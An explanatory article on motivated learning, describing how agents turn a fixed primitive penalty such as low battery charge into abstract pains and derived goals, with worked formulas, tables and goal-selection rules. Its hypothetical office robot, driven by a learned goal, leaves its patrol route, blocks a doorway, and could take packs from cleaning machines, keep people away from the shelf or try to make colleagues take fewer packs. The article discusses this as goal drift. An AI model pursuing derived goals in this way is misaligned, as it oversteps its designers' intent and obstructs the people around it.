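# How agents can derive intermediate goals from fixed primitive penalty signals

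## What does it mean to derive a goal from a penalty?

A learning agent is a machine or program that changes how it acts based on what followed its earlier actions. Its designer has to supply some standard of success. One option is to build in a few negative signals, such as hunger in a simulated animal or low charge in a robot, and leave the agent to learn everything else. Such a signal is called a primitive penalty signal, or primitive pain. The designer, or evolution in the case of animals, defines the signal, and the agent can act to reduce it but cannot redefine it. An agent derives a goal when it starts to pursue another state of the world because that state helped reduce a penalty in the past.

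Suppose a robot patrols an office building at night on swappable battery packs. Its one built-in signal is a penalty that is zero when the pack is full and grows as the charge runs down. The designer programmed only the patrol route. In its first week, the robot runs out of charge most nights. By trial and error, it finds that a fresh pack from the storeroom shelf returns the penalty to zero. The shelf is then empty for a few nights, and the robot finds that it can restock it from a crate in the basement. A month later, it leaves its route while its pack is full, checks the shelf, brings up two more packs from the basement and parks in the storeroom doorway, blocking people's way.

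The robot is hypothetical, but its penalty closely resembles one in Janusz Starzyk's *Motivation in Embodied Intelligence* (2008). The paper treats battery level as a persistent threat to any agent that depends on it. As the charge gradually falls, the discomfort from the energy sensor rises until the agent acts to relieve it.

### Rewards, penalties and values

Most of the terms used here to describe what the robot does come from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error to maximise the expected sum of a numerical reward. The definitions follow *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto.

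The agent is whatever makes the choices. The textbook counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, so the agent is usually only part of the machine. The robot's wheels and battery belong to the environment, and so does the circuit that computes the penalty. A state is the situation as it appears to the agent when it chooses. If the pack can be full, half empty or flat, and the shelf stocked or bare, there are six states. An action is one of the agent's options, which here are to patrol for one step, swap packs, or fetch packs from the basement. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and a penalty is a reward below zero. In this example, the robot receives 0 after a step that ends with a full pack, −1 if the pack is half empty and −2 if it is flat.

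A reward scores only the step just taken, while a value function estimates the total reward to expect from a state onwards, given the agent's way of acting. Most methods discount that total by multiplying a reward by a fixed number between 0 and 1, the discount rate, for each further step of delay. At a rate of 0.9, a penalty of 2 that arrives at the tenth step from now counts as about 0.8, and at a rate of 0.5 it counts as about 0.004.

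Suppose two nights both begin with a full pack, and each step of patrol drains half of it. On the first night the shelf stays stocked, so the robot alternates between patrolling and swapping, and its rewards run −1, 0, −1, 0 and so on. On the second night the shelf is bare and nobody will ever refill it, so the rewards are −1 at the first step and −2 at every later step. The value of the starting state on each night is as follows.

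| Discount rate | Full pack, stocked shelf | Full pack, bare shelf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −1.3 | −3 |
| 0.9 | −5.3 | −19 |

The penalty is zero at the start of both nights, whether the shelf is stocked or bare. With a discount rate of 0, only the next step counts, so the shelf makes no difference. With a rate of 0.9, the bare shelf is already more than three times as bad as the stocked one.

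A reward-only agent is a reinforcement learner whose only standard of success is the reward its designer defined. If it looks far enough ahead, it already has reason to visit the basement with a full pack. Seeing the robot haul batteries at full charge therefore isn't enough to tell whether it has acquired a goal of its own.

### Cue, subgoal and derived goal

*Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) defines a goal as a set of world states, interchangeable for the purpose at hand, that an agent in a certain situation desires to achieve through its own action. "Six packs on the shelf" qualifies because the robot can bring it about and check that it has done so, and it doesn't matter which packs it uses or how warm the corridor is. "Less penalty" doesn't qualify because no particular state would complete the job, and neither does a sunny day, because no agent can produce one. On this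 reading, an agent derives a goal from a penalty when it starts with a number that should be small and works out a set of states to bring about.

Other people use the word "goal" more loosely. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) notes that in computational reinforcement learning, a goal is usually just the objective that the agent optimises. In that sense, the office robot has only one goal, which was fixed when it was made. The paper itself adopts a definition close to Rolf and Asada's, a representation of a future state that an agent is motivated to realise.

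A derived goal is easy to confuse with a predictive cue. Suppose an amber lamp on the pack lights up shortly before the charge drops to half. The robot will learn that the lamp predicts a penalty, and can then set off for the storeroom a little earlier. The lamp is useful only as information, because changing it does not affect the charge. A robot that treated the lamp as the problem would tape over it and still run out of charge.

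Subgoals are easier to confuse with derived goals, because the agent does pursue them. To swap packs, the robot has to open the storeroom door. The open door is a subgoal, a step the robot pursues only as part of carrying out a goal it has already chosen. Once the fresh pack is in, the door no longer needs to be open. *Motivated learning for the development of autonomous systems* (Starzyk, Graham and colleagues, 2012) makes the distinction with a household example. For an agent that has decided to buy food, driving to the store, picking out the produce and paying for it are subgoals, but earning money is a goal in its own right, which the agent creates when it needs to buy food.

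The stocked shelf is like the money in that the robot attends to it even when no swap is under way and the penalty is zero. In Starzyk and colleagues' account, this happens because the agent has formed an abstract pain, a negative signal that it creates for itself when something it has learned to need is missing. Their agent learns to eat when hungry, and can then register the pain of having no food even when it is not hungry. Relieving the abstract pain earns an internal reward, whether or not the primitive pain was active at the time.

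Some designs rely on the primitive signal alone. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot for which the value of contact with the charger depends on its charge. Contact is worth 0.7 when the battery is at 0.3 of capacity and, by the same rule, nothing when it is full. The textbook's recycling robot receives a reward of 1 for each empty can it collects and −3 whenever it runs down and somebody has to rescue it. Its list of actions at high charge omits recharging, on the grounds that recharging then would always be foolish. That is true if the charger is always available, but the office robot depends on a shelf that other people can empty, so some attention to energy makes sense even at full charge.

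The boundary between subgoal and derived goal is not always this clear. Molinaro and Collins describe how agents that repeatedly satisfy a basic need can develop preferences for particular subgoals, because they store the value of having set them instead of recomputing it each time. If the robot came to prefer an open storeroom door even when no swap was coming up, the open door would have changed from a subgoal to a derived goal in the sense used here.

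Removing the reason for the robot's behaviour is a better test than watching it at full charge. If the robot were wired to the mains, its charge would never drop again. A reward-only agent with up-to-date estimates would then assign the shelf no value, and every entry in the table above would go to zero. An agent with an abstract pain for missing packs would keep hauling them up from the basement until that pain faded.

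The theories disagree about whether a derived goal itself motivates the agent. Rolf and Asada hold that goals only describe what an agent desires, while the rewards determine it. On their view a goal is a summary, which at worst can be wrong or out of date. In the account of Starzyk and colleagues, the derived goal itself motivates the agent. How far a derived goal can diverge from the original penalty depends a good deal on which of these designs an engineer builds.

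### Why a designer would fix so little

A primitive penalty is easy to specify. The office robot's needs only a voltage sensor and one line of arithmetic. A full list of the robot's goals would have to mention shelves, crates, doors and delivery days, and it would be obsolete as soon as the company moved to a building with charging docks in the walls, while the penalty would still work unchanged. In their scheme, Baldassarre and colleagues keep a robot's basic motives, which can include a hardwired need such as a sufficiently charged battery, independent of any particular surroundings. The robot has to discover which concrete states satisfy those motives wherever it is.

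The textbook's second argument for putting little into the reward is that extra signals can do harm. It advises that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In its example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces as well as for winning may capture pieces even when this loses the game. Knowledge about good methods belongs elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial value function, where experience can correct it.

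An agent that forms an abstract pain for missing battery packs attaches a penalty to a means, which is what the textbook tells its designer not to do. This need not be a mistake, since the agent bases the new signal on what worked in its own experience and can revise it later, whereas the designer of the chess program was guessing in advance. But the risk is of the same kind, and the robot in the doorway is a small example.

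A signal that leaves the means open also doesn't distinguish acceptable means from unacceptable ones. Going to the basement lowers the office robot's penalty, but pulling the packs out of the cleaning machines or keeping everyone else away from the shelf lowers it just as well. The designer presumably had a view on the last two, but the voltage reading doesn't reflect it.

One question is whether an agent can derive useful goals from fixed primitive penalties alone. Researchers were slow to take it up. *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011) found a great deal of work on how machines achieve goals and much less on how and why they should generate them, and in 2014 Rolf and Asada still called the learning of goals essentially unsolved. Both judgements are more than a decade old, and neither settles what a penalty-driven agent can do.

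The other question is whether the derived goals match what the designer intended. Starzyk and colleagues write that their machine may pursue goals different from those its designer set, and may neglect a primitive pain while an abstract one dominates. They consider this largely a strength, because the agent can learn while conditions are good what it will need when they worsen. Baldassarre and colleagues see the same freedom as a difficulty. What they call the purpose-desire alignment problem is how to make sure that the motives a robot starts with or acquires match what its designers and users want from it. They are concerned first with robots that explore out of curiosity, which might search a personal bag or enter a forbidden room, but the problem also applies to a robot that started from a penalty. In this report, goal drift means a growing gap between the goals an agent pursues and the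 objective its designer intended.

A derived goal is most useful when it prompts the agent to act before the penalty rises. During that time, however, the agent cannot tell from the penalty whether the goal has gone wrong.

The idea of deriving goals from a penalty is older than the robots that use it. It draws on drive theories in psychology, which trace behaviour to bodily needs, and on feedback control in engineering, which holds a quantity at a chosen level. Starzyk points to machines of the early 1950s that sought goals and kept their own quantities within prescribed ranges. In robotics, the proposal that a machine should build further goals on top of such needs developed from about 2008, first in Starzyk's chapter and then in motivated learning, a method in which an agent builds abstract pains from primitive ones and acts on the strongest.

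*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects reward to the regulation of an animal's internal state, and *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) applies a similar idea to machines, including robots that monitor their own energy. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) gives a navigating agent a motivational signal computed from its battery level and elapsed mission time. This signal is nearly the same as the office robot's, except that it also depends on time. The resulting penalty grows with the deficit and suppresses wasteful behaviour.

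## How does a primitive pain give rise to a new goal?

The office robot began with one voltage penalty and, a month later, was restocking a shelf while its own battery was full. Motivated learning offers a mechanism for that kind of change. Starzyk called it a goal creation system in a 2008 chapter. Starzyk, Graham and colleagues (2012) define it under its current name and give most of the rules described here, although their graphs are still labelled "GC", for goal creation. It was meant partly to improve on reinforcement learning, which, according to the chapter *Motivated Learning for Computational Intelligence*, copes poorly with changing environments.

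The 2012 definition has five parts:

- The designer explicitly defines the primitive pain signals.
- The agent earns a reward for reducing them.
- On the basis of these signals, the agent creates abstract motivations and chooses its goals.
- It earns an internal reward for satisfying any of its goals, primitive or abstract.
- It has a body and works in a hostile environment.

"Pain" here covers every kind of discomfort or pressure, including fear and anger. The body can be simulated, as long as it has sensors and some means of acting. An environment counts as hostile even if resources are merely scarce, as in an office where people keep emptying the battery shelf. In the 2012 experiments, the environment is hostile because supplies run down unless the agent renews them.

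### How a pain leads to an action

The mechanism is a network of simulated neurons, each of which holds a number. A pain centre holds the current level of one pain. A memory neuron beside it holds the level from before the agent's last action, and a comparator subtracts one from the other. Starzyk's 2008 version writes the result as

*r* = earlier pain − current pain.

If hunger is 0.6 before the agent eats and 0.1 afterwards, *r* is 0.5, and the network strengthens the connection that led to eating. In the 2008 simulation, hunger rises by 0.1 at every step without a meal, so if the agent studied instead of eating, its hunger would rise from 0.6 to 0.7. *r* would then be −0.1, and the network would weaken the connection from hunger to studying.

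In the 2012 paper, these connections run from the pain centres to action neurons. Each action neuron stands for one operation paired with one object, such as "eat" with "food". The simplest experiment has five objects (food, a grocery, a bank, an office and a school) and five operations (eat, buy, withdraw, work and study). Only five of the 25 possible pairs do anything useful.

Every pain centre has a link to every action neuron, and the link's weight determines how strongly that pain drives that action. The weights start out random, but the paper recommends values very close to the middle of the permitted range, so a hungry agent initially has almost no preference for eating over studying. The agent tries the action with the strongest link, and the comparator registers whether the pain went down. If the object an action needs is missing, a separate neuron blocks that action, so the agent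 doesn't try to eat when there is no food.

The weight of the link then changes by

step size × min(|ceiling − *w*|, *w*),

where *w* is the current weight. The change is upwards if the pain fell and downwards if it rose. With a ceiling of 1 and a step size of 0.5, which is the paper's setting for quick learning, a link that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.75 after one success, then to 0.88 and 0.94. Three failures would take it to 0.25, 0.13 and 0.06 instead.

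Weights therefore change fastest in the middle of the range, where the agent has no settled view of the action, and very little near either end. This keeps one unlucky trial from undoing a strong habit, but it also makes the agent slow to reconsider an action it has rejected. After the three failures above, five successes in a row would bring the link back to only 0.47.

The network also rescales all the links from the same pain centre to keep their sum constant, which these figures leave out. Strengthening the link to one action therefore weakens the links to the others. At the end of training, the network deletes any action whose incoming links are all weak, such as eating money in the paper's example.

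Under the 2008 rule, a link changed in proportion to *r*, so larger relief had more effect, and the changes shrank each time the agent adjusted the same link. The 2012 formula has no term for the size of the relief.

In both versions, the comparator detects that a pain fell, but not what caused the fall. Suppose a colleague put a fresh battery pack in the office robot while it was pushing a door open. The link from low charge to door-opening would get stronger, although the new pack had restored the charge. Further trials would probably correct the mistake, because the charge usually keeps falling after the robot opens a door.

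### From hunger to a job

So far, the agent has only learned how to respond to hunger. It gets new goals from one more rule, which makes an object more important when an action involving it relieves a pain. From then on, the object's absence can be painful too. Starzyk's lecture slides, *Machine motivation and cognition* (2015), show the resulting hierarchy as sugar level, food, money and job, connected by eating, spending and working.

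Hunger is the only pain in this chain that the designer defines. When the sugar level falls, the agent tries one thing after another until it eats some food and the hunger drops. This success creates the next pain, lack of food.

The pain from lack of food rarely matters while food is plentiful, but it grows as supplies run down, until the agent looks for a way to relieve it. In one example from Starzyk and colleagues, the agent opens a refrigerator and sees food inside. The pain goes down before the agent eats anything, because the food sensor inhibits the pain centre for lack of food. The link from lack of food to opening the refrigerator becomes stronger. The network also stores an expectation that opening the refrigerator leads to food, which the agent can use later for planning.

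When the refrigerator is empty, the agent explores again, or somebody instructs it, and it finds that spending money in a store makes food available. Its hunger may be the same as before, but the lack of food is less severe. This is enough to make money important, so lack of money becomes a new abstract pain. When the money runs out, the agent discovers that working brings in more. Since it needs a job to work, lack of a job becomes painful as well.

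In the 2012 simulation, the chain has one more link and ends at the school. Studying there produces job opportunities without using anything up, so the agent never has to learn how to replenish the school.

At each link in the chain, the agent develops a new pain only after it succeeds in relieving one it already had. It doesn't miss money, for example, until it has used some to relieve another pain. *Simulation of a Motivated Learning Agent* (Starzyk, Graham and Puzio, 2013) shows that lack of money caused an agent no pain during the first 5,000 steps, because the agent had not yet discovered what money was good for. In the 2008 experiment, which had a similar chain from food to school, the agent took only 200 to 300 steps on average to develop all its abstract pains and learn how to relieve them.

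Different primitive pains can lead to the same goal. Starzyk's chapter points out that the goal of earning money could come from the need to buy food, to pay a heating bill, or both. Earning relieves the lack of money, but the agent stays as hungry and cold as before until it spends some. A goal can also be only distantly related to the pain it came from. One of Starzyk's slides starts with being thirsty and being dirty, and leads through wells and reservoirs to raising taxes and building ecotourism.

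### How strong is the new pain?

The strength of an abstract pain depends on how hard the missing thing is to find and on how useful it has been. Starzyk and colleagues express the difficulty as a bias:

*B* = −log₂(estimated probability of finding the resource).

If the agent always finds food, *B* is 0. If it finds food half the time, *B* is 1, and each further halving of the probability adds 1. The usefulness is a learned number called the bias weight. The pain is the product of the two:

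*P* = *B* × bias weight.

This pain is the product of a bias and a bias weight, so it is zero if either is zero. An agent that has never used money has a bias weight of 0 for it and feels no pain however poor it is. The bias is 0 when the agent's supply of money is unlimited, so there is no pain in that case either, however useful money has been. In the office, the robot would need some experience both of taking packs from the shelf and of finding it bare before it felt this kind of pain.

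All bias weights start at 0, so at first the agent responds only to its primitive pain. Each time a resource helps to relieve a pain, the weight moves a fixed fraction of the way towards a ceiling:

new weight = old weight + rate × (ceiling − old weight).

The 2013 paper sets the rate at 0.08 and the ceiling at 0.5. The first successful meal therefore raises the weight for food from 0 to 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04. The second adds 0.08 × 0.46, bringing it to about 0.077, and the third brings it to about 0.11. If the agent finds food a quarter of the time, *B* is 2, and the pain of lacking food after three meals is about 0.22. The agent ignores pains below a threshold (0.2 in the main 2012 example), so it starts to act on a lack of food only after the third successful meal.

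This example takes the threshold and the formula for *B* from a 2012 paper, and the rate and the ceiling from a 2013 paper by the same authors, which calculates *B* differently. It illustrates how the rules work together and doesn't reproduce a particular simulation. With the same constants, the pain of lacking food develops as follows.

| Successful meals | Bias weight | Pain if food turns up half the time | Pain if a quarter | Pain if an eighth |
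| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Very many | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The new goal appears sooner when food is scarce. The agent needs two meals to pass the threshold if it finds food an eighth of the time, and seven if it finds food half the time. If it finds food more than about 76% of the time, the pain stays below 0.2 even at the highest possible weight, and the agent never starts acting on a lack of food.

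The threshold matters about as much. The 2008 experiment used 0.1 and the 2013 simulation used 0.3. If food were available a quarter of the time, the agent would need two meals to pass the lower threshold and five to pass the higher one.

In the simulations, the agent causes much of the scarcity itself. The probability of finding a resource in the simplest environment is 1/(1 + *k*/*s*), where *k* is the number of times the agent has used the resource since last renewing it and *s* is a constant, which was 10 in the 2008 experiment. Each meal therefore teaches the agent that food is useful and leaves less of it to find. If the supply starts full and the other constants are as before, the pain passes 0.2 at the eighth meal. The agent can still find food 56% of the time at that point, so its concern about supplies begins well before they run out.

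The published results are consistent with this explanation. In the first hundred steps of the simplest 2012 experiment, the pain for lack of food reaches the threshold in fewer and fewer steps. Starzyk and colleagues attribute this to the growing importance of food as the agent learns that food relieves hunger. The peaks of hunger itself are also highest early on and then get lower.

The 2013 simulations show that too much or too little scarcity can stop the process. When food was plentiful, the agent learned nothing new once its hunger was under control. When resources were sparse from the start, it ran out of things to experiment with before it had found all the useful actions. The starting quantities had to be adjusted to lie between these extremes. A designer who wants an agent to derive goals from a penalty may therefore need to control the difficulty of its early environment as well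 as the penalty.

### How a goal fades

The bias weights can also fall. The weight for money falls if the agent spends money and gets no relief, and it falls slightly each time the agent relieves a lack of money. So when the agent goes to work and gets paid, the weight for a job rises and the weight for money falls slightly.

The most important case is disuse. If the agent doesn't use an action for a long time, the network gradually weakens the links to that action and similarly weakens the associated abstract pain. Starzyk and colleagues give the example of money. An agent may need to make money to support life, but if the weights didn't decline, an internal stimulus could push it to keep making money when it no longer needs any or already has enough to last a long time. The decline is meant to keep an abstract pain in proportion to the lower-level pain that gave rise to it.

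The 2008 chapter already included a small, continual decrease in all the bias weights, but for a different reason. Starzyk wanted the agent to drop goals that had become outdated, either because the environment had changed or because the agent had found a better way of doing things. This is compatible with the later reason, which is to stop the agent from overvaluing its own goals.

How quickly a goal fades depends on the constants, and the 2013 values make it fade very slowly. At each step in which the agent doesn't use a resource, the bias weight loses 0.01% of its value, so it takes about 6,900 steps to halve. In the worked example, three meals were enough to push the pain of lacking food over the threshold. If food then stopped being useful but remained just as hard to find, the pain would take about 1,000 steps to drop back below the threshold, or about 16,000 if the weight started close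 to its ceiling.

This imbalance is sensible because an essential resource, like a winter coat, can go unused for a long time, and an agent that quickly lost interest in it would have to relearn its value every year. But an agent that had come to value money highly could also keep earning it for thousands of steps after it stopped being useful. The 2012 paper acknowledges that a constant rate of decline is a simplification and that judging whether a goal is still worthwhile may require a more complex mechanism.

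### What the agent doesn't have to learn

The 2012 network contains a ready-made pain centre for every sensory input. When the agent "creates" the pain of lacking money, it switches on one of these existing centres by raising its bias weight from 0 to a positive value. The agent's sensors therefore determine in advance which pains it can develop. An agent with inputs for food, a grocery, a bank, an office and a school can develop a pain for the lack of any of these, but not for the lack of company, because it has no input for company. The office robot could develop a pain about the shelf only if its designer had given it an input that distinguishes a stocked shelf from an empty one.

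Starzyk and colleagues also predefined the agent's concepts and motor operations for simplicity. They say this doesn't limit the method's ability to learn new concepts and skills, but they didn't test this in their experiments. In the 2013 simulation, "eat food from bowl" is a single command, and a built-in action tree breaks it down into steps such as walking to the food and picking it up. The agent also has a built-in curiosity, which makes it explore when no other pain is active.

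The 2012 paper also allows a designer to build in links between primitive pains and the actions that relieve them, much as a baby doesn't have to discover sucking by trial and error. It recommends a protective training environment that gradually becomes more complex, where someone monitors the agent's development.

The agent still has to learn which of the candidate pains matter, how much each one matters, and which action relieves it. That is a lot to learn, since nobody tells the agent that studying leads by several steps to dinner. But it is closer to discovering the structure of a small, well-labelled world than to inventing goals from nothing. An office robot with a camera would have no such labels, so it would first have to work out that shelves exist.

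As of the 2012 paper, nobody had built a robot that used the method. The 2013 agent ran in a three-dimensional world built in the NeoAxis game engine, partly because a physical robot would have cost money and taken effort to design.

### Later versions

Later papers kept the basic mechanism but widened the range of things that can cause pain. The 2013 agent can learn that some resources are undesired, meaning that they increase a pain. A resource produces no bias until the agent has enough experience with it to tell whether it is desired or undesired. The bias now depends on how the current amount of a resource compares with a desired amount, rather than on the probability of finding it, and the comparison is reversed for undesired resources. The bias weight now rises whether the resource reduced or increased the pain, because the agent should attend to harmful resources too.

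With this change, somebody has to decide the desired amount. In *Advancing motivated learning with goal creation* (Graham, Starzyk and colleagues, 2014), the agent sets the minimum amount automatically. The designer still fixes the primitive pain, but no longer decides how much food or money is enough.

A later version of the agent has a semantic memory, a graph of associations between the things in its environment, which makes it easier for the agent to learn to achieve its goals. *Building Representations in Motivated Learning* (Galus and Starzyk, 2021) includes the method in a book-length model of the conscious mind.

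Graham and colleagues added pains about what other agents do, so that an unwelcome action can trigger a pain just as a missing resource can. *Needs, Pains, and Motivations in Autonomous Agents* (Starzyk, Graham and Puzio, 2017) develops this further with an agent that learns how to respond to desired and undesired events and forms abstract goals about them. An office robot of this kind could develop a pain that is triggered when a colleague takes a pack from the shelf, and then look for actions that make colleagues do so less often.

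## How does the agent choose among its goals and carry one out?

An agent often has several active pains at once, but it can only do one thing at a time. In motivated learning, what Starzyk and colleagues call a winner-take-all competition selects the strongest pain, and reducing that pain becomes the agent's goal. A second competition, among the possible actions, determines how the agent pursues that goal.

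Suppose a simulated agent has a hunger of 0.5, a pain of 0.4 because little food is left at home, and a pain of 0.1 because it is short of money. The threshold for acting on a pain is again 0.2. The numbers are invented, but as in the published simulations, relieving one pain uses up something else.

| Step | Hunger | Lack of food | Lack of money | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
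| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Eats |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Buys food |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Works |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0 | Explores |

At step 1, the food shortage is well above the threshold but doesn't affect the choice, and eating makes the shortage worse. At step 2, the agent goes shopping although it isn't hungry.

The agent's attention moves on as soon as the winning pain falls below the next strongest, which can happen long before it falls below the threshold. If the meal had reduced hunger only to 0.35, the agent would have gone shopping while still hungry. Starzyk and colleagues describe this as solving a minimax problem, or making the worst pain as small as possible.

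### Exploring when nothing else is pressing

The agent explores at step 4 because of its built-in curiosity, which is a constant pain just above the threshold, at 0.21 for example. It therefore explores only when its other pains are weaker than that.

A curious agent favours actions whose effects it doesn't yet know. For each action it calculates a certainty,

*C* = 1 − min(*w*, 1 − *w*),

where *w* is the weight of the link from a pain to that action, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the action's curiosity value by 1 − *C*. An untried action with a weight of 0.5 keeps half its value. An action with a weight of 0.94 or 0.06 keeps only 6%, because the agent already knows whether it works. The curiosity links also weaken as the agent learns, and once they are all weak it stops exploring until it comes across something new.

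Curiosity can't create a new goal by itself. An agent that eats out of curiosity learns that eating relieves hunger but doesn't learn to value food, because the bias weights change only when one of the other pains prompted the action. Exploring also uses up resources. In the 2012 simulation, the agent's behaviour became more regular once its curiosity ran out.

### When something is missing

The agent may choose an action that it can't carry out yet. To deal with this, Starzyk and colleagues place an intention neuron in front of each action neuron. If a hungry agent has no food and no money, the network works as follows:

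1. Hunger wins, and the agent forms the intention to eat. There is no food, so a blocking neuron stops the action.
2. The blocked intention activates a subgoal, which is to get food. The subgoal then inhibits the intention to eat.
3. The subgoal leads to the intention to buy food. There is no money, so this intention is blocked too and activates a further subgoal, which is to get money.
4. Working is possible, so the agent works. The money unblocks buying, and the food then unblocks eating.

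To pursue a subgoal, the agent uses links that it learned earlier, when it was relieving the corresponding abstract pain. For example, it already knows that buying is a good response to a lack of food. The block is enough to start the subgoal, even if that pain is not above the threshold. If an action needs several resources, each missing one has its own blocking neuron, and the strengths of the links determine the order in which the agent gets them.

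Chains like this can become circular. For example, an agent may have to patch a hole in a bucket, with each step requiring another until it needs a bucket to finish the repair. The network has inhibited the intention to use the bucket since the start of the chain, so the agent has to find another way.

There may not be another way. Starzyk and colleagues say that complex goals also require a mechanism that detects failure, returns to an earlier stage and tries different subgoals.

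### Taking distance into account

The basic rule does not account for how long an action will take. Suppose the agent from the first table is standing in a shop with money in hand, and its pains are again 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Buying food takes 2 steps, and eating takes 20 because the agent has to walk 18 steps home first. Under winner-take-all, it walks home, eats, walks back and buys food, which takes 40 steps, whereas buying food before going home to eat would take 22.

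Starzyk and colleagues addressed this in 2013 with an "opportunistic" agent, which calculates a value for each candidate action and takes the one with the highest. The value depends on four things:

- the estimated change in the pain over one cycle of the simulation
- the current level of the pain
- the time the action itself takes
- the time needed to travel to where the agent can perform it.

The agent estimates travel time from distance. In a simplified version of the rule, each goal's score is its expected relief divided by the total time. Eating scores 0.5/20 = 0.025 and buying scores 0.4/2 = 0.2, so the agent buys the food before going home.

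Graham, Starzyk and Jachyra (2015), in *Opportunistic Behavior in Motivated Learning Agents*, found that an opportunistic agent did better than one that used motivated learning alone. They attribute this to the opportunistic agent minimising the average of all its needs instead of the largest one.

### Other ways to choose

Other researchers have proposed selection rules that don't rank goals by the strongest pain. To compare these rules, suppose the agent in the shop could also work or study, and is still learning to do both. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches its chosen goal, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a goal it can reach sooner has a higher value.

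| Goal | Change in total pain | Steps expected | Steps actually needed | Expected value | Actual value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eat at home | −0.4 | 20 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Buy food | −0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Work | −0.1 | 35 | 69 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Study | 0 | 120 | 91 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Alternatively, the agent could give each need a weight, add them up, and choose the action that reduces the total most. With equal weights, the agent goes home to eat. Eating reduces hunger by 0.5 and increases the lack of food by 0.1, while buying food reduces the lack of food by 0.4 and increases the lack of money by 0.2. If the lack of food had more than 1.4 times the weight of each of the other two needs, the agent would buy food instead. The choice therefore depends on weights that somebody has to set.

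*Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) uses a related weighted sum. Its agent learns from a single reward, the sum of three weighted terms minus a fourth weight times pain. Pain here is the agent's own estimate of the probability that it is in a hidden state of pain. The agent in Addison's *La VIDA* (2026) instead looks for goals that are useful and also fit its motivations. In Addison's experiments, the agent pursued more useful goals with a motivation system than without one.

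The agent can also choose goals by learning progress, going where its prediction errors are shrinking fastest. This works better than seeking large errors, because an agent that seeks large errors can get stuck on something unpredictable. With the values in the table, the agent would probably choose work, because its estimate for work is off by 0.2, compared with 0.1 for studying, so there is more error to remove. It has nothing left to learn about eating or buying.

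Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an agent should choose the goal with the highest expected prediction error. A prediction error is the difference between how well things turn out at a given step and how well the agent expected them to. Gershman adds up the discounted errors over all future steps. Each intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, which leaves

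expected prediction error = actual value − estimated value.

This assumes that the estimate stays fixed, or changes only slowly, while the agent adds up the errors. In the example, the result is 0 for eating and buying, −0.2 for work and +0.1 for studying, so the agent studies. Unlike learning progress, this measure depends on the sign of the errors. Gershman's agent avoids activities that would turn out worse than expected, such as work in this example, even if it could learn from them.

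Once a goal is fixed, maximising expected prediction error is equivalent to maximising value, so the agent still takes an efficient route. After it has learned what to expect, the error vanishes and it moves on to another goal. An agent that chose the goal with the highest value would buy food repeatedly, because that is the nearest goal it can achieve. The rule is also hard to cheat, because an agent that declared every state rewarding would come to expect the reward everywhere, and the error would again be zero.

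In practice, the agent doesn't know the actual values, so it needs some way to predict its own surprises. Gershman says the framework isn't yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm, and leaves open whether it would scale to very large sets of goals.

Neither learning progress nor Gershman's basic rule depends on how hungry the agent is, so an agent that used only one of them would lose interest in eating once it had mastered it. Gershman also offers a version that mixes in ordinary value, and in this example a weight of only about 0.15 on value is enough to make the agent buy food instead of studying. But value here measures how soon the agent can reach a goal, not how much it needs to. Both rules seem better suited to choosing what to practise when needs are under control, a choice that motivated learning leaves to curiosity.

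### Switching too often

Winner-take-all works badly when two pains are nearly equal and the agent has to travel between the places that relieve them. Suppose hunger is 0.50 and thirst is 0.48, and the food and water are five steps apart. Each step of eating or drinking lowers the relevant pain by 0.1, and any pain the agent isn't relieving rises by 0.01 per step.

The agent starts at the food. After one step of eating, hunger is 0.40 and thirst is 0.49, so it leaves for the water. It arrives with thirst at 0.54 and drinks for one step, after which hunger is the stronger pain, so it goes back to the food. The round trip takes 12 steps, and the agent spends only two of them eating or drinking. Hunger is now 0.51 and thirst is 0.49, both slightly worse than when it started.

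If the agent had finished eating first, then walked to the water and drunk its fill, hunger would be 0.11 and thirst would be zero after 16 steps. The agent in the 2012 experiments didn't have to travel between resources, so those experiments don't show how much this problem matters in practice. The 2013 rule should reduce the problem, because the agent doesn't have to travel to food that is already in front of it.

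Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Flexible latching*, call this kind of rapid switching dithering. They studied it in simulated animals that eat, drink, groom each other and explore. Eating and drinking have equal priority and come before the other two. Each need has an energy level, which falls by 0.1 per step and rises by a net 1 per step while the animal is meeting the need. They compared three rules for when to stop:

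- Without a latch, the animal starts eating when its energy falls below a threshold and stops as soon as it is back at the threshold. The surplus is at most 0.9, which lasts nine steps. Even an animal with only one urgent need would therefore never get far from its food.
- With a strict latch, the animal continues until it reaches a second, higher threshold. If the two thresholds are 70 units apart, it then has 700 steps for other things.
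- With a flexible latch, there is a third threshold between the other two. If something interrupts the animal when it is above this middle level, it treats the need as satisfied.

The flexible latch fixes a weakness of the strict one. If an animal's grooming partner leaves just before the animal is satisfied, a strict latch might make it spend five minutes looking for another partner to get the last five seconds of grooming. Rohlfshagen and Bryson report that the flexible latch made the agents much more efficient at handling competing goals and needed very little extra code. Motivated learning as described in 2012 has one threshold, so it is closest to the version without a latch, though a second threshold would be a small addition.

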